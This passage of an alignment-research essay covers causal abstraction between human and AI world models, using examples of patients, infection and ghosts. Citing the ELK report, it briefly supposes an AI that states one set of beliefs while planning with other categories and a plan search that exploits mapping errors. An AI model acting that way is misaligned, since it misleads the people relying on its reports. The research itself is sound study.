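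Another explanation is that people have the right graph but calculate badly. In that case we should keep the graph and discard their estimates. To check whether the AI's model agrees with a person's, we would compute what the person's graph implies instead of asking the person.

These explanations make different predictions. If people are using a hidden cause, one set of probabilities should fit all of a person's answers, and extra time or payment for accuracy shouldn't remove the effect. If they are making mistakes, more care should reduce the effect. Hidden causes can't explain every error. Shin and Gerstenberg cite Ludwin-Peery and colleagues' study of physical reasoning, which found a conjunction fallacy, in which people rate two events together as more likely than one of them alone. No probability distribution allows this, however many hidden causes it includes.

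The most troubling possibility for an abstraction map is that people have no single model and assemble an answer to each question from whatever fragments come to mind. We then couldn't test for agreement under intervention, because the human side would have no definite value to compare. We could translate each fragment separately, but we would need a rule for resolving conflicts between them. Demski's proposal suggests using whatever model the person would endorse after noticing the conflict.

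The existing evidence doesn't clearly show which of these explanations is right, and different errors may have different causes. It does show that exact agreement with a person's stated probabilities is a poor test of τ. Matching the direction of effects, which people get right more often, seems safer.

### Why a capable AI system should have a model

An AI system could in principle work without a world model. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that a system can behave intelligently by continually perceiving and acting, without any internal representation. Many successful AI systems have no component designed as a world model.

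Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that a system which adapts well enough to changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. In their setup, an agent observes some of the variables in its environment and makes a decision, and its utility depends on both the decision and the environment. Someone then intervenes on the environment's variables, possibly at random, and tells the agent what kind of change they made. If the agent makes the best decision after every such change, its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect its utility, including variables it never observes.

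Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor has to assess the patients' risks straight away, without experimenting. To do this well after any such move, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI would need the same knowledge to do as well.

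The proof works by finding the point at which the agent switches its prediction. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) gives a numerical example, which we restate here in terms of a drug. An agent predicts whether a patient will recover, and scores 1 if it is right. Without the drug, 70% of patients stay ill, but we don't know this figure and want to learn it from the agent's predictions. We tell the agent that the patient goes without the drug with probability q, and that otherwise someone makes sure the patient recovers. The probability of staying ill is then 0.7q, so the agent stops predicting illness once q falls below 5/7. From that switching point, we can calculate 0.5 ÷ (5/7) = 0.7. A similar procedure for patients who get the drug shows that 10% stay ill. Since the two figures differ, the agent's predictions imply that the drug affects recovery.

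If an agent is only nearly optimal, its decisions determine an approximate causal model. The model's errors grow in proportion to the agent's losses when those losses are small, and the model may lack weak causal links. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find nearly optimal decisions after any of these changes.

The theorem needs several strong assumptions:

- The agent copes with every change of this kind, to every variable in the environment.
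- No single way of deciding is best under all the changes. Otherwise an agent could adapt without knowing anything.
- We know the agent's utility function.
- The environment isn't one of a few finely tuned exceptions, such as one where a variable changes how widely an outcome varies but never its average.
- The agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine its utility.

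That last assumption rules out most of what we want an AI system to do, including giving drugs. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a version of the result without it. The assumption about utility is harder to drop. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a trained system may have learned a goal that matches its training objective only in situations like those it trained on.

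### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, start from a different ability, that of pursuing many goals in one unchanging environment. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences. The agent has to achieve every goal with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. Its choices then determine the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to some other state, with an error of at most

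√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

We can recover P by giving the agent either-or goals. For example, the agent's first move might commit it either to the goal that a drug works at most k times in its next n uses, or to the goal that the drug works more than k times. The value of k at which the agent switches between these goals shows roughly how often it expects the drug to work.

If the drug works 20% of the time and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.06 for n = 100 and 0.02 for n = 1,000. The bound is much less useful for rare events. For a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, the error at n = 100 could be nearly 0.005, about five times the true probability. An agent can therefore meet this standard while knowing almost nothing about rare disasters, even though people may care about them a lot.

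In a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, the researchers trained agents that failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The average error in the recovered model still shrank at about the predicted rate, 1/√n, as the agents learned to handle goals of greater length n. An agent that only pursues goals it can achieve with its next action needs no world model, and no procedure can recover one from its choices.

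This result gives less causal information than the theorem about changing environments. If a state records both Sick and Cough at the same moment, the probabilities of moving between states usually don't show which causes the other. They do show what happens after each action, so a system that can suppress coughs still has to learn what suppressing them does to the infection.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and can't see the full state of the world, if δ is below 1/2. Even an agent that can't tell any states apart must know the underlying probabilities if its goals are about the true states, though it may achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. But an optimal agent whose goals are only about observations doesn't need to know the underlying world.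 So a system whose only goal is that nobody hears coughing isn't guaranteed to have a model of infection for τ to translate from.

The theorems show that we could work out a model from the agent's choices, using variables that we supply. They don't show that the agent's internal states contain those variables, or that it plans with the model. To make the abstraction map τ a function of those internal states, we would also have to look inside the agent.

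The procedures also require us to tell the agent about changes and goals in terms it understands. Telling an AI system to suppose that Sick is 0 works only if it already knows what we mean by Sick. Friedl and colleagues avoid this problem in their analysis by assuming that the world and the AI's beliefs have the same variables.

### Recovering a person's model from their choices

The theorems recover the true probabilities because they assume that the agent succeeds, so they don't show that the same procedures would find a person's model. We could offer a person many choices, see where they switch, and calculate probabilities from that. But a person who trusts cough syrup doesn't succeed, and we want the model they actually have, even where it's wrong.

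Richens and colleagues describe a variant for this case. If the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model, the same algorithm returns that model, within the same error bound. This assumes that the person has one model and acts on it consistently, which the psychological evidence leaves in doubt. Finding a model that fits someone's choices also doesn't prove that they have it, since it may be possible to fit beliefs and a utility function to random behavior.

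The person's utility function is also unknown. Halpern and Piermont avoid assuming one by starting from the person's preferences between interventions. Suppose a patient is indifferent between taking an antibiotic and taking it while someone also sets Sick to 0. Then the patient presumably believes that the antibiotic would make them well. Halpern and Piermont prove that if a person's preferences satisfy five axioms, some causal model, probabilities and utilities together explain all those preferences. In *Causality* (2018), Schenone gives axioms under which a person's preferences determine a unique causal graph.

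Indifference can mislead us, because a patient who didn't care about being sick would also see no point in the extra intervention. Halpern and Piermont show that preferences determine the causal equations, in every situation the person considers possible, exactly when this ambiguity never arises. Even then, preferences don't separate probabilities from utilities. Utilities in this framework can depend on the outside factors, so doubling all the utilities in one situation and halving its probability relative to the others leaves every preference unchanged. Demski illustrated this problem with the vaccine. The method also needs a complete list of variables before it starts.

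Ordinary behavior reflects only a person's estimates, but we can learn more from their preferences between imagined interventions. For example, we can ask whether they would want a stranger on another continent to be happy. We can also ask whether they would rather be cured without knowing it or stay ill and believe they were cured. If they choose the cure, their utility depends on Sick itself and not on their estimate of it. But if they have never had to distinguish the infection from the inflammation it causes, we still can't tell from their answer which of the two Sick corresponds to.

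## When neither model refines the other

Causal abstraction usually starts with a function τ from states of the AI model to states of the human model. Such a function exists only if the AI model refines the human model, meaning that the AI model's state determines the human model's state. An AI model can be far more detailed than the human model and still fail this condition if it omits a single distinction that the human model includes. If the human model also omits distinctions that the AI model includes, neither model refines the other, and the two are cross-cutting.

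### Four states of the world

Suppose a person counts anyone with an infection as sick, whether or not their airways are inflamed. An AI system that predicts how well people breathe has a variable for inflamed airways but none for infection. Infection and inflammation can each be present or absent, so there are four possible states of the world.

| State | Infection | Inflammation | Human model | AI model | Equal probabilities | Unequal probabilities |
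|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | Sick | Inflamed | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 2 | yes | no | Sick | Clear | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 3 | no | yes | Well | Inflamed | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 4 | no | no | Well | Clear | 0.25 | 0.4 |

The human model groups state 1 with 2 and state 3 with 4, while the AI model groups 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. If the AI model's state is Inflamed, the patient may be sick (state 1) or well (state 3), and no function can map Inflamed to both sick and well.

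With equal probabilities, half of the inflamed patients are sick, and so are half of the others. The AI's variable therefore gives no information about Sick, and the full 1 bit of uncertainty remains. With the unequal probabilities, someone who guesses that inflamed patients are sick and the rest are well is right 80% of the time, but 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain.

Suppose the AI system uses this 80% rule as its map and compares two treatments. An anti-inflammatory drug clears the airways but doesn't affect the infection. An antibiotic ends the infection at once, but any inflammation takes longer to settle.

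| Treatment | Probability of Inflamed | Probability of Sick by the 80% rule | True probability of Sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| anti-inflammatory drug | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| antibiotic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The system would choose the drug that cures nobody over the one that cures everybody. Before treatment, the rule worked because four out of five patients with clear airways were in state 4. The anti-inflammatory drug moves patients from state 1 to state 2 and from state 3 to state 4, so half of the patients with clear airways now have an infection. Any action that changes the mix of states within one of the AI model's groups can break the correlation, and the model can't represent that change. The more treatments the system considers, the more likely it is to find one that clears the airways without curing anyone.

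The theorem on natural latents would rule out this kind of failure, but its conditions don't hold here. Two good tests for infection would still tend to agree among patients with equally inflamed airways, so inflammation doesn't mediate between the tests.

### How an AI model could come to differ

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), describes several ways the two models might differ. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond by predicting what a camera will show. People want to ask the system whether the diamond is still there. In an easy case, the AI model records what is at every point in space, while the human model has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "out of the country". We can then compute the human variable by checking each point for the diamond.

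In general, Christiano and colleagues expect each human variable to be a function of the AI's variables, but they say they can't specify these functions precisely or explain why they should exist. Their intuition is that both models predict well because both correspond to reality, so we could translate from the AI model to reality and from there to the human model. This can fail, as in the four-state example, where "inflamed" corresponds to two states of reality that correspond to different states of the human model.

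One kind of mismatch arises when the AI model uses a deeper theory of physics. People might think in terms of solid objects and fluids while the AI model contains only atoms. Here the AI model refines the human model, so τ exists, although it may be very complicated. Christiano and colleagues consider this case useful to picture but not very likely. If it did occur, they would expect translation to be relatively easy, because scientists could trace how the new structures make up the old ones.

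The AI model might instead use higher-level concepts that leave out what people care about. Their example is a system that makes long-range forecasts from unfamiliar principles of sociology, without referring to what individuals want or believe. They say these principles can of course be translated into predictions about individuals, but that seems right only if the system also keeps information about individuals somewhere. A forecast that a tenth of a city will move away doesn't settle whether a particular family will, and no translation can recover a fact the model left out.

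They worry most about disorderly mismatches, in which the AI's concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level versions of ours. A system might mix its beliefs about the world with rules of thumb about how to think, or it might reason directly from correlations that have no hierarchy. As evidence that this could happen, they note that researchers in 2021 could recognize only some of the computation inside large language models. This is weak evidence, since a computation may look strange only because nobody has worked it out yet. They also consider it plausible that these models mostly use human concepts.

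The report also considers having people adopt whatever model predicts best. But that model may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". It could also keep the variables but change what they mean, which would be worse if nobody noticed.

### Cross-cutting categories in science

Cross-cutting categories are common in science and don't imply a mistake. *Natural Kinds and Crosscutting Categories* (Khalidi, 1998) gives the example of parasites and insects. A flea is both, a tapeworm is only a parasite, and a fly is only an insect. If we add an oak tree, which is neither, we have the same pattern as the patient's four states. *Natural Kinds* (Khalidi, 2023) adds the example of ice, which belongs with liquid water if we sort by substance and with table salt if we sort by phase.

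Zoologists group animals by descent and parasitologists group them by how they live, and both groupings support predictions. Biologists have found, for instance, that after a parasite enters a new host, specific triggers start each stage of its development. Neither field needs to replace the other's categories, and Khalidi concludes that we shouldn't expect to translate one set into the other, "any more than we should expect genetics to be translatable into cosmology".

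Two models can both describe real patterns and still cross-cut if their users want to know different things, so we can't assume that any two good models will share their main variables. Khalidi's account also suggests that cross-cutting is less likely when users share a goal. He explains that medical categories have largely replaced folk categories of disease because doctors and patients both want to treat disease and relieve symptoms. By analogy, an AI system trained to make patients well may end up with categories closer to theirs than one trained to predict breathing. This extrapolates from human science, though, and even in medicine the replacement can lose something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, the bacteriologist Ludwik Fleck argued in 1935 that a newer concept of disease was not a fully adequate substitute for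 the old one.

Thomas Kuhn found the same pattern in scientific revolutions. Ptolemy's astronomy counts the sun as a planet and the Earth as something else, while Copernicus's does the reverse, and both count Mars as a planet. In *The Road Since Structure*, Kuhn (1990) argues that someone using Ptolemy's categories therefore can't express the claim that planets travel around the sun. A historian can learn both systems, but Kuhn says this produces "bilinguals, not translators", and that bilinguals have to remember which system they are using.

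Kuhn also borrows an example from linguistics. French has several words for floor coverings, and none of them matches the English "mat". Whenever "the cat sat on the mat" is true, some French sentence describes the same situation, but no single French sentence is true in exactly those situations. A translator can choose the right French word by looking at the floor, but has to guess if given only the English sentence.

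### Adding the missing distinction

The translator who can see the floor has a common refinement, a model detailed enough to determine the state of both other models. For the patient, the smallest common refinement records both infection and inflammation, which separates all four states. The person's values then carry over completely, with a utility of −1 in states 1 and 2 and 0 in states 3 and 4. Any two models that sort the same possible states of the world have a common refinement, because it only has to record how each model sorts them.

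Neither party has this model, and they can't build it just by pooling what they know. Suppose the person knows that half of all patients have an infection, and according to the AI's model, half have inflamed airways. Both facts hold under either the equal or the unequal probabilities. To find out whether infection and inflammation tend to occur together, someone has to check the same patients for both. Building the model also requires learning what each treatment does in all four states.

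Combining the categories may also mean choosing between theories. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* explains that Kuhn thought a scientist can't simply add an old category to a new theory, because the same objects would then fall under two sets of laws, which can lead to contradictory expectations. This is a problem for the sun, which can't both circle the Earth and stay at the center, but not for parasites and insects, or for infection and inflammation. Even so, a modern astronomer can still list everything Ptolemy called a planet. Similarly, an AI system could keep a person's way of sorting things and drop the mistaken laws that came with it, which would preserve values that depend only on the sorting.

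De Blanc suggests a related approach, in which designers specify one large model, give utilities for only some of its states, and have the agent generalize to the rest. This suits a common refinement of the two models, which may separate cases that the person never had to distinguish. Someone who has always counted infections as sickness might decide that an infection that never causes symptoms doesn't matter. Their old utility function still assigns that infection a utility, but they may no longer agree with it.

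An AI system that only learns to predict may not add the missing distinction unless doing so improves its predictions. A system that predicts coughs for a whole household would benefit from tracking infections, because they spread, but one that predicts a single patient's breathing might gain very little. The theorem that adaptable agents learn causal models doesn't guarantee that the system will learn the distinction, because the theorem covers only variables that affect the agent's own utility.

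### Keeping only what both models share

We could instead look for a coarser model that both sides already have. To find the most detailed one, we merge any states that either model merges, and repeat until no merges are left. In the patient example, the human model merges state 1 with 2 and state 3 with 4, and the AI model merges 1 with 3. All four states end up in one group, so the coarser model can't represent any of the person's preferences among them.

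The result is better if both models also have a state in which the patient is dead. The shared model then has two states, alive and dead, which preserve the person's preference for staying alive but not their preference for being well. An AI system using this model would accept a treatment that infected every patient if it reduced the risk of death even slightly. The person might accept that trade, but the system would make it without considering their view. A shared coarse model therefore seems more useful for ruling out plans that kill the patient than for choosing among the rest.

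The method is also fragile, because the four states would still merge even if states 2 and 3 each had a probability of one in a million. The same fragility makes Gács and Körner's measure of shared information zero for most pairs of noisy variables. Ignoring rare states would make Inflamed match Sick almost perfectly, but a state that is rare without treatment can become common when the AI system acts. For example, the anti-inflammatory drug puts every infected patient in state 2.

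### Giving each AI state a probability

A probabilistic map assigns each state of the AI model a probability for each state of the human model. With the unequal probabilities, it maps Inflamed to Sick with probability 0.8 and Clear to Sick with probability 0.2, so their expected utilities are −0.8 and −0.2. Clear still ranks above Inflamed, as it should, but the difference in utility shrinks from 1 to 0.6. With the equal probabilities, both expected utilities are −0.5, so the person's preference is lost.

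This map is reasonable for decisions that don't change the mix of states, such as which patients a doctor should examine first. It fails for choices between the two drugs because it is the same 80% rule with the uncertainty made explicit. We could fit a separate map for each treatment, but that would require measuring infection in patients who had received each one. We would then have most of the data needed for the common refinement, and little reason to keep using the AI's original variable alone. We would also have no data to fit a map for a treatment the system had just invented.

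### De Blanc's maps in both directions

De Blanc's two corridors are a case where neither model refines the other. His best map from the new corridor to the old splits the new corridor's middle location about equally between the old corridor's two inner locations. The map he fitted in the other direction sends the old corridor's second location to the new corridor's second location with probability 0.715 and to its middle location with probability 0.270.

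The map splits the new middle location because of the effects of moving. If it sent that location entirely to the old second location, one step left would lead to the old left end, which translates back to the new left end. The agent should instead be at the new second location. De Blanc measures error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another. It heavily penalizes giving the correct result a probability near zero, and splitting the middle location avoids doing so.

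In an online discussion titled *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader pointed out that the paper doesn't explain its choice of measure, and that the measure gives different results depending on which distribution is treated as the true one. De Blanc partly deals with this asymmetry by adding the translation errors in both directions. He doesn't argue for this measure over others, and a different one might produce different maps. Another reader thought it was too early to look for a specific algorithm while so many philosophical problems about changing models were still open.

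Translating a location into the other model and back shows how much information the maps lose. The ends always come back as themselves, whichever model we start from. Each inner location of the old model comes back as itself about 85% of the time, but the middle location of the new model does so only 28% of the time. De Blanc's claim that we can nearly recover the initial information is too generous for that middle location.

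The map preserves the agent's original goal because that goal concerns an end. Suppose the agent had instead wanted to stand one step from the right end. Composing this goal with the map gives the matching new location a utility of 1, but it also gives the middle location about 0.5, even though the middle is two steps from the end. The best place to stand is unchanged, but the agent's choices between gambles change. Suppose it can either stay in the middle or accept a gamble with a 40% chance of reaching the matching location and a 60% chance of reaching the left end. Under the original goal, the gamble is worth 0.4 and the middle is worth 0, so the agent should gamble. Under the translated goal, the middle is worth about 0.5, so the agent stays there.

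A more serious weakness is that the method can find a perfect fit between models that describe different things. Suppose the four states are equally likely, and patients cough on 90% of mornings with both conditions, 50% with one and 10% with neither. Infected patients then cough on 70% of mornings on average and uninfected patients on 30%, and the figures for inflamed and clear airways are the same. If neither condition changes and there are no treatments to compare, the human model and the AI model have identical structures. De Blanc's method ignores how the states are labeled, so it would translate Inflamed as Sick with no error. But inflammation is independent of infection in this example, so the translation would preserve none of the person's preference for being well.

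De Blanc reasonably expects two models of the same reality to resemble each other, but similar models can still sort the same patients differently. Checking a few patients for both conditions would expose the mistake.

### Whether predicting speech requires human distinctions

An AI system that predicts what people say seems to need the distinctions they make. If patients accurately report whether they have an infection, a system that tracks only inflammation will predict their answers badly. To predict every answer correctly, the system would need a state that determines whether the patient has an infection, and the two models would then no longer be cross-cutting. This is a good reason to expect systems trained on human text to have many human distinctions somewhere.

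People's answers depend on their evidence. Suppose patients rely on a home test that is right 90% of the time, and half of them are infected. A system could predict their answers perfectly from the test results alone and still have 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether each patient is infected. Predicting more of what people say over a longer period would give it a reason to track infection itself, since a doctor may later correct the diagnosis or a housemate may fall ill. It has no such reason to track facts that never affect what anyone says, which could include the fate of a relative who disappeared and was never heard from again.

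Knowing what a word means is also different from knowing whether it applies. Christiano and colleagues say that a model understands a question if it can predict people's answers to almost any hypothetical question that would clarify its terms. For example, would people say that someone with inflamed airways but no infection is sick? A model that correctly predicts "no" has learned how people classify cases that are described to them, but it may still be unable to tell which description fits a given patient.

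Even a system that has both the concept and the facts may not use them when it plans. Like Kuhn's bilingual, it might use one set of categories in conversation and another to choose actions. Christiano and colleagues worry that as models become harder to understand, it will be less clear whether they are stating their own beliefs or only predicting what a person would say. A system could correctly say that anti-inflammatory drugs don't cure infections and still choose treatments by how well they clear the airways.

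## When only part of the human model has a counterpart

An AI model may have a good counterpart for a patient's concept of health but none for the family curse the patient worries about. Its predictions may match the patient's for antibiotics but not for prayer. A partial match can still be useful if we know which part to rely on.

A match can be partial in four ways, each of which relaxes a different part of the equation for exact transformations, τ(P_AI[i]) = P_H[ω(i)].

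| What is partial | Definition | In the patient example |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | τ gives values for only some of the human variables, and the two sides agree about those | τ covers Sick and Cough but not Cursed |
| Interventions | the equation holds for every intervention in a set I, and ω is undefined outside I | "remove strain 1 only" has no hard counterpart |
| Contexts | the equation holds for every distribution over the outside factors in a set A | a single cough rate for Sick is exact where strain 2 never occurs |
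| Accuracy | the two sides differ by at most α, on some measure of distance | with unequal strains, a single cough rate can be off by 0.3 |

A real match will usually combine all four, covering certain variables, under certain interventions, in certain contexts, to within some α. Adding variables, interventions or contexts can raise the worst-case error but never lower it, so a small α means little unless we know which ones it covers.

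Some definitions allow for limited coverage. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), τ and ω are partial functions, so some states of the detailed model and some interventions on it have no counterpart. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) pairs each intervention with the outcomes on which the models must agree. We could use this to require agreement about a drug's effect on Sick but not about its effect on Cough.

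### Worst-case and average error

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern argue in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) that coarse models in science are generally only approximate. One of their examples is a model of El Niño that other researchers learned from detailed maps of wind and sea temperature. The model had a state that corresponded to El Niño, but its predictions weren't exact.

Their definition relaxes τ-abstraction. For each allowed intervention and each setting of the outside factors, they measure the distance between the two human states that τ-abstraction requires to be equal. The human model is a τ-α approximate abstraction if this distance is at most α for the worst combination of intervention and setting. With α = 0, this is an ordinary τ-abstraction. For probabilistic models, they average the distance over the outside factors but still take the worst intervention. Another version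 limits the probability of an error larger than some threshold, for people who care only about serious mistakes.

In the patient example with unequal strains, the human model has one cough rate for sick patients, while the true rate is 0.9 with strain 1 and 0.3 with strain 2 alone. Of the patients who are sick without treatment, 71% have strain 1 and 29% have only strain 2.

| Cough rate for Sick | Error with strain 1 | Error with strain 2 alone | Worst case | Average over the usual mix |
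|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.17 |

Choosing 0.6 minimizes the worst-case error, which is 0.3 either way. Choosing 0.9 minimizes the average error, and choosing the observed rate of 0.73 minimizes the average squared error. But 0.9 is off by 0.6 for everyone who is still sick after a drug removes strain 1.

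Later work often uses averages. Felekis, Zennaro and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions*, choose a probability distribution q over interventions and define the error of τ as

the average, over interventions i drawn from q, of D(τ(P_AI[i]), P_H[ω(i)])

where D measures how much two distributions differ. They weight all interventions equally, though a modeler can give more weight to the important ones. This makes sense if we know which interventions will come up. An AI system that searches for plans picks its own interventions, and if errors make some plans look better than they are, the search will tend to find those plans. Worst-case error is the safer measure for this purpose.

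But one bizarre intervention can make the worst-case error too large to be useful. Beckers and colleagues give the example of setting a room to 70°F. In principle someone could do this by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but nobody heats a room that way, and a heater with a fan spreads the warmth fairly evenly. They therefore allow a probability distribution over the ways of carrying out each coarse intervention. This works well for heaters, but for a capable AI system that finds its own ways to make a patient well, the distribution would be a guess about what the system will do.

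Averaging over patients can hide errors too. In the earlier example, the treatment kills half of the population and saves the other half, so a human model in which treatment doesn't affect survival predicts the right survival rate but is wrong about every patient. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) addresses this by calculating the error separately for each setting of the outside factors before combining the results.

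**How much error can a person's values tolerate?** Beckers and colleagues leave the choice of distance to the user, since one researcher may care about errors in predicted height and another may not. Here, the distance should reflect the person's utility function. Suppose moving a distance d in the human model never changes utility by more than K × d. If the expected distance is at most α for every intervention, a person who evaluates plans with the human model gets each plan's expected utility right to within Kα. They can put two plans in the wrong order only if the plans' true expected utilities differ by at most 2Kα. For someone who assigns −1 to coughing and 0 to not coughing, an α of 0.3 guarantees the right order only when the plans differ by more than 0.6, which is a weak guarantee because they can differ by at most 1. But someone who cares only about being well loses nothing if the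 AI system predicts with its own model, because the human model's wrong cough rate doesn't affect U(τ(s)).

Errors also add up when we translate in stages, for instance from the AI model to a textbook and then from the textbook to the patient. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) defines an error measure for which the errors of the two stages put an upper limit on the total. Beckers and colleagues point out that when the detailed model is itself slightly wrong, τ can magnify its errors. For example, if a patient counts as sick above a million bacteria, miscounting by one can change the value of Sick.

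Correcting the human model's equations doesn't always remove the error. In a medical version of an example from Beckers and colleagues, infection causes inflammation, inflammation causes fatigue, and a person lumps infection and fatigue together as "illness". Illness then both causes inflammation and results from it, which no model without circular equations can represent.

A very low error can be a bad sign, because a model can achieve it by leaving out too much. In *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023) consider a laboratory that wants to simplify its model of smoking and lung cancer. One candidate keeps smoking and a general health index, and has an error of about 0.385. Another has a single state and an error of 0, since it makes no predictions that could be wrong. Zennaro and colleagues recommend also measuring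 lost information, by translating the detailed model's input into the coarse model, predicting there, translating the result back and comparing it with the detailed prediction. Similarly, if designers can drop any human variable that fits badly, they could get a perfect match by dropping everything the person cares about.

### Maps that hold only in some contexts

Where strain 2 never occurs, a cough rate of 0.9 for sick patients is exactly right. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2025) gives a definition that covers such cases. An environment is a probability distribution over the outside factors, and an abstraction context is a set of environments together with a set of interventions. An exact transformation has to work in one environment, and a uniform transformation has to work in every possible environment. The paper's definition requires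 the transformation to work in every environment in the chosen set.

Let p be the share of sick patients who have only strain 2. Sick patients then cough at a rate of 0.9 − 0.6p. If p is always 0, the figure 0.9 is exact. If p can be anything up to one half, the best single figure is 0.75, which is off by at most 0.15. If p can take any value from 0 to 1, the best figure is again 0.6, which is off by at most 0.3.

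Felekis and colleagues learn a map from data by minimizing the worst-case error over all environments within a certain distance of the observed one, while averaging over interventions. In their experiments, this beat earlier methods when the environment shifted. The method suits a system that has a known list of actions and uncertain surroundings. But a system's actions can also change its surroundings. For example, widespread use of the drug against strain 1 would leave strain 2 as the main cause of sickness, and the figure of 0.9 would no longer hold. Something has to check that the context still holds, and the check may need variables that only the AI model has, such as whether strain 2 is present.

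Researchers who study the inside of neural networks also use matches that hold only in some contexts. Pîslar (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, assigned different simple causal models to different inputs of GPT-2 small, an early language model, after fine-tuning it on two toy tasks. The more inputs the simple models explained, the less accurately they explained them. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) splits a network's inputs into those where a proposed explanation works and those where it doesn't, then looks for what distinguishes the two groups. For the patient, this method might show that the single cough rate works for strain 1 and fails for strain 2, which would suggest dividing Sick into two conditions.

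### Merging states that behave differently

Exact definitions of abstraction don't allow a map to merge two states with different effects. In *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, Xia and Bareinboim (2025) drop this requirement, which they call the abstract invariance condition. In their example, two insurance companies sell three plans. Customers on plans 1 and 3 have a 90% chance of getting a claim approved, and customers on plan 2 have a 10% chance. A data scientist labels plans 1 and 2 "cheap" and wants to know how choosing a cheap plan affects the chance of approval. The question has no answer under the exact definitions, because the label merges two plans with different effects.

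Xia and Bareinboim treat "choose a cheap plan" as a random draw from the plans that the label covers, weighted by how often the company sells each one. The first company sells plan 1 four times as often as plan 2, so the chance of approval is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The second company's sales are the reverse, so its chance is 0.26. They prove that for any constructive map, this approach produces a coarse model that agrees with the detailed one on every observational, interventional and counterfactual question. In the patient example, do(Sick = 1) would mean giving the patient an infection drawn from the usual mix, and 0.73 would be exactly right.

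This agreement has several drawbacks. An intervention no longer has one definite effect, so the answer to "what if I get sick?" is an average over conditions that the patient may want to distinguish. The weights in that average are also a choice. One alternative is to give every underlying state equal weight, which Zennaro and colleagues do in some of their measures, though they warn that it may be physically meaningless. There are three ways to be sick (strain 1, strain 2 or both), so equal weights would give a cough rate of 0.70 instead of 0.73. The usual weights also go out of date when a treatment changes the mix of strains.

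The coarse model may also need new causal arrows. In the detailed model, the insurance company affects approval only through the plan. In the coarse model, it also has a direct effect, because knowing the company helps to tell which cheap plan the customer has. Similarly, if travelers tend to catch strain 2, the patient's model would need an arrow from travel to coughing, even though the patient thinks travel matters only by making people sick. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* gives rules for adding these arrows. A data scientist can build whatever coarse model fits, but a patient already has one. If the patient's model lacks the new arrow, the method shows what would have to change, but the patient still has to decide whether to change it.

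### Ghosts

Some human variables have no counterpart in the AI's model, however much error we allow. Wentworth's example in *The Pointers Problem* is someone who wants ghosts to be happy, and doesn't just want to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, τ could return a null value, the nearest substitute or an error.

A null value treats the ghosts as absent. If the person's utility is the sum of everyone's happiness, including the ghosts', then the ghosts add zero to every state and don't affect how the AI system ranks plans. That seems right if nothing else depends on the ghosts. Demski's clarification of *The Pointers Problem* describes a harder case, where people try to please the ghosts of their ancestors and justify honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives as ways to do so. If honesty matters in their model only because lies upset the ghosts, a null value removes the reason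 not to lie.

When a concept has no counterpart in the AI's model, the nearest substitute may be a bad translation. Suppose the family believes that offerings make the ghosts happy and that happy ghosts let the family sleep well. In the AI's model, offerings help the family sleep because the family believes the ghosts are happy. A map chosen for agreement under intervention could therefore translate "the ghosts are happy" as "the family thinks the ghosts are happy", which the person in Wentworth's example specifically doesn't want. Better substitutes may exist, but behavior won't reliably identify them because, as one commenter pointed out, people who light incense for ghosts may also do it to fit in with their neighbors or because they like incense.

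Returning an error leaves the decision open. Demski lists three ways someone might react to learning that there are no ghosts. They might keep their other values and drop the ghost-based explanations for them, give up everything they had justified by ghosts, or try to work out which of those values they would have held anyway. Someone for whom ghosts are central might not trust their first reaction, and would want help thinking it through before an AI system acted on it. One critic replied that few of a person's values are likely to depend on ghosts, so the rest would guide them much as before. That is probably true of most people who believe in ghosts, but it doesn't help in Demski's case, where ghosts are central to what the person values.

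An error leaves U(τ(s)) undefined, because one of its inputs is missing. The system could still compare two plans whenever the person would rank them the same way regardless of what happened to the ghosts, and ask the person about the rest. This seems the best default. The system can use a null value once the person agrees that nothing else depended on the ghosts, or a substitute if the person chooses it.

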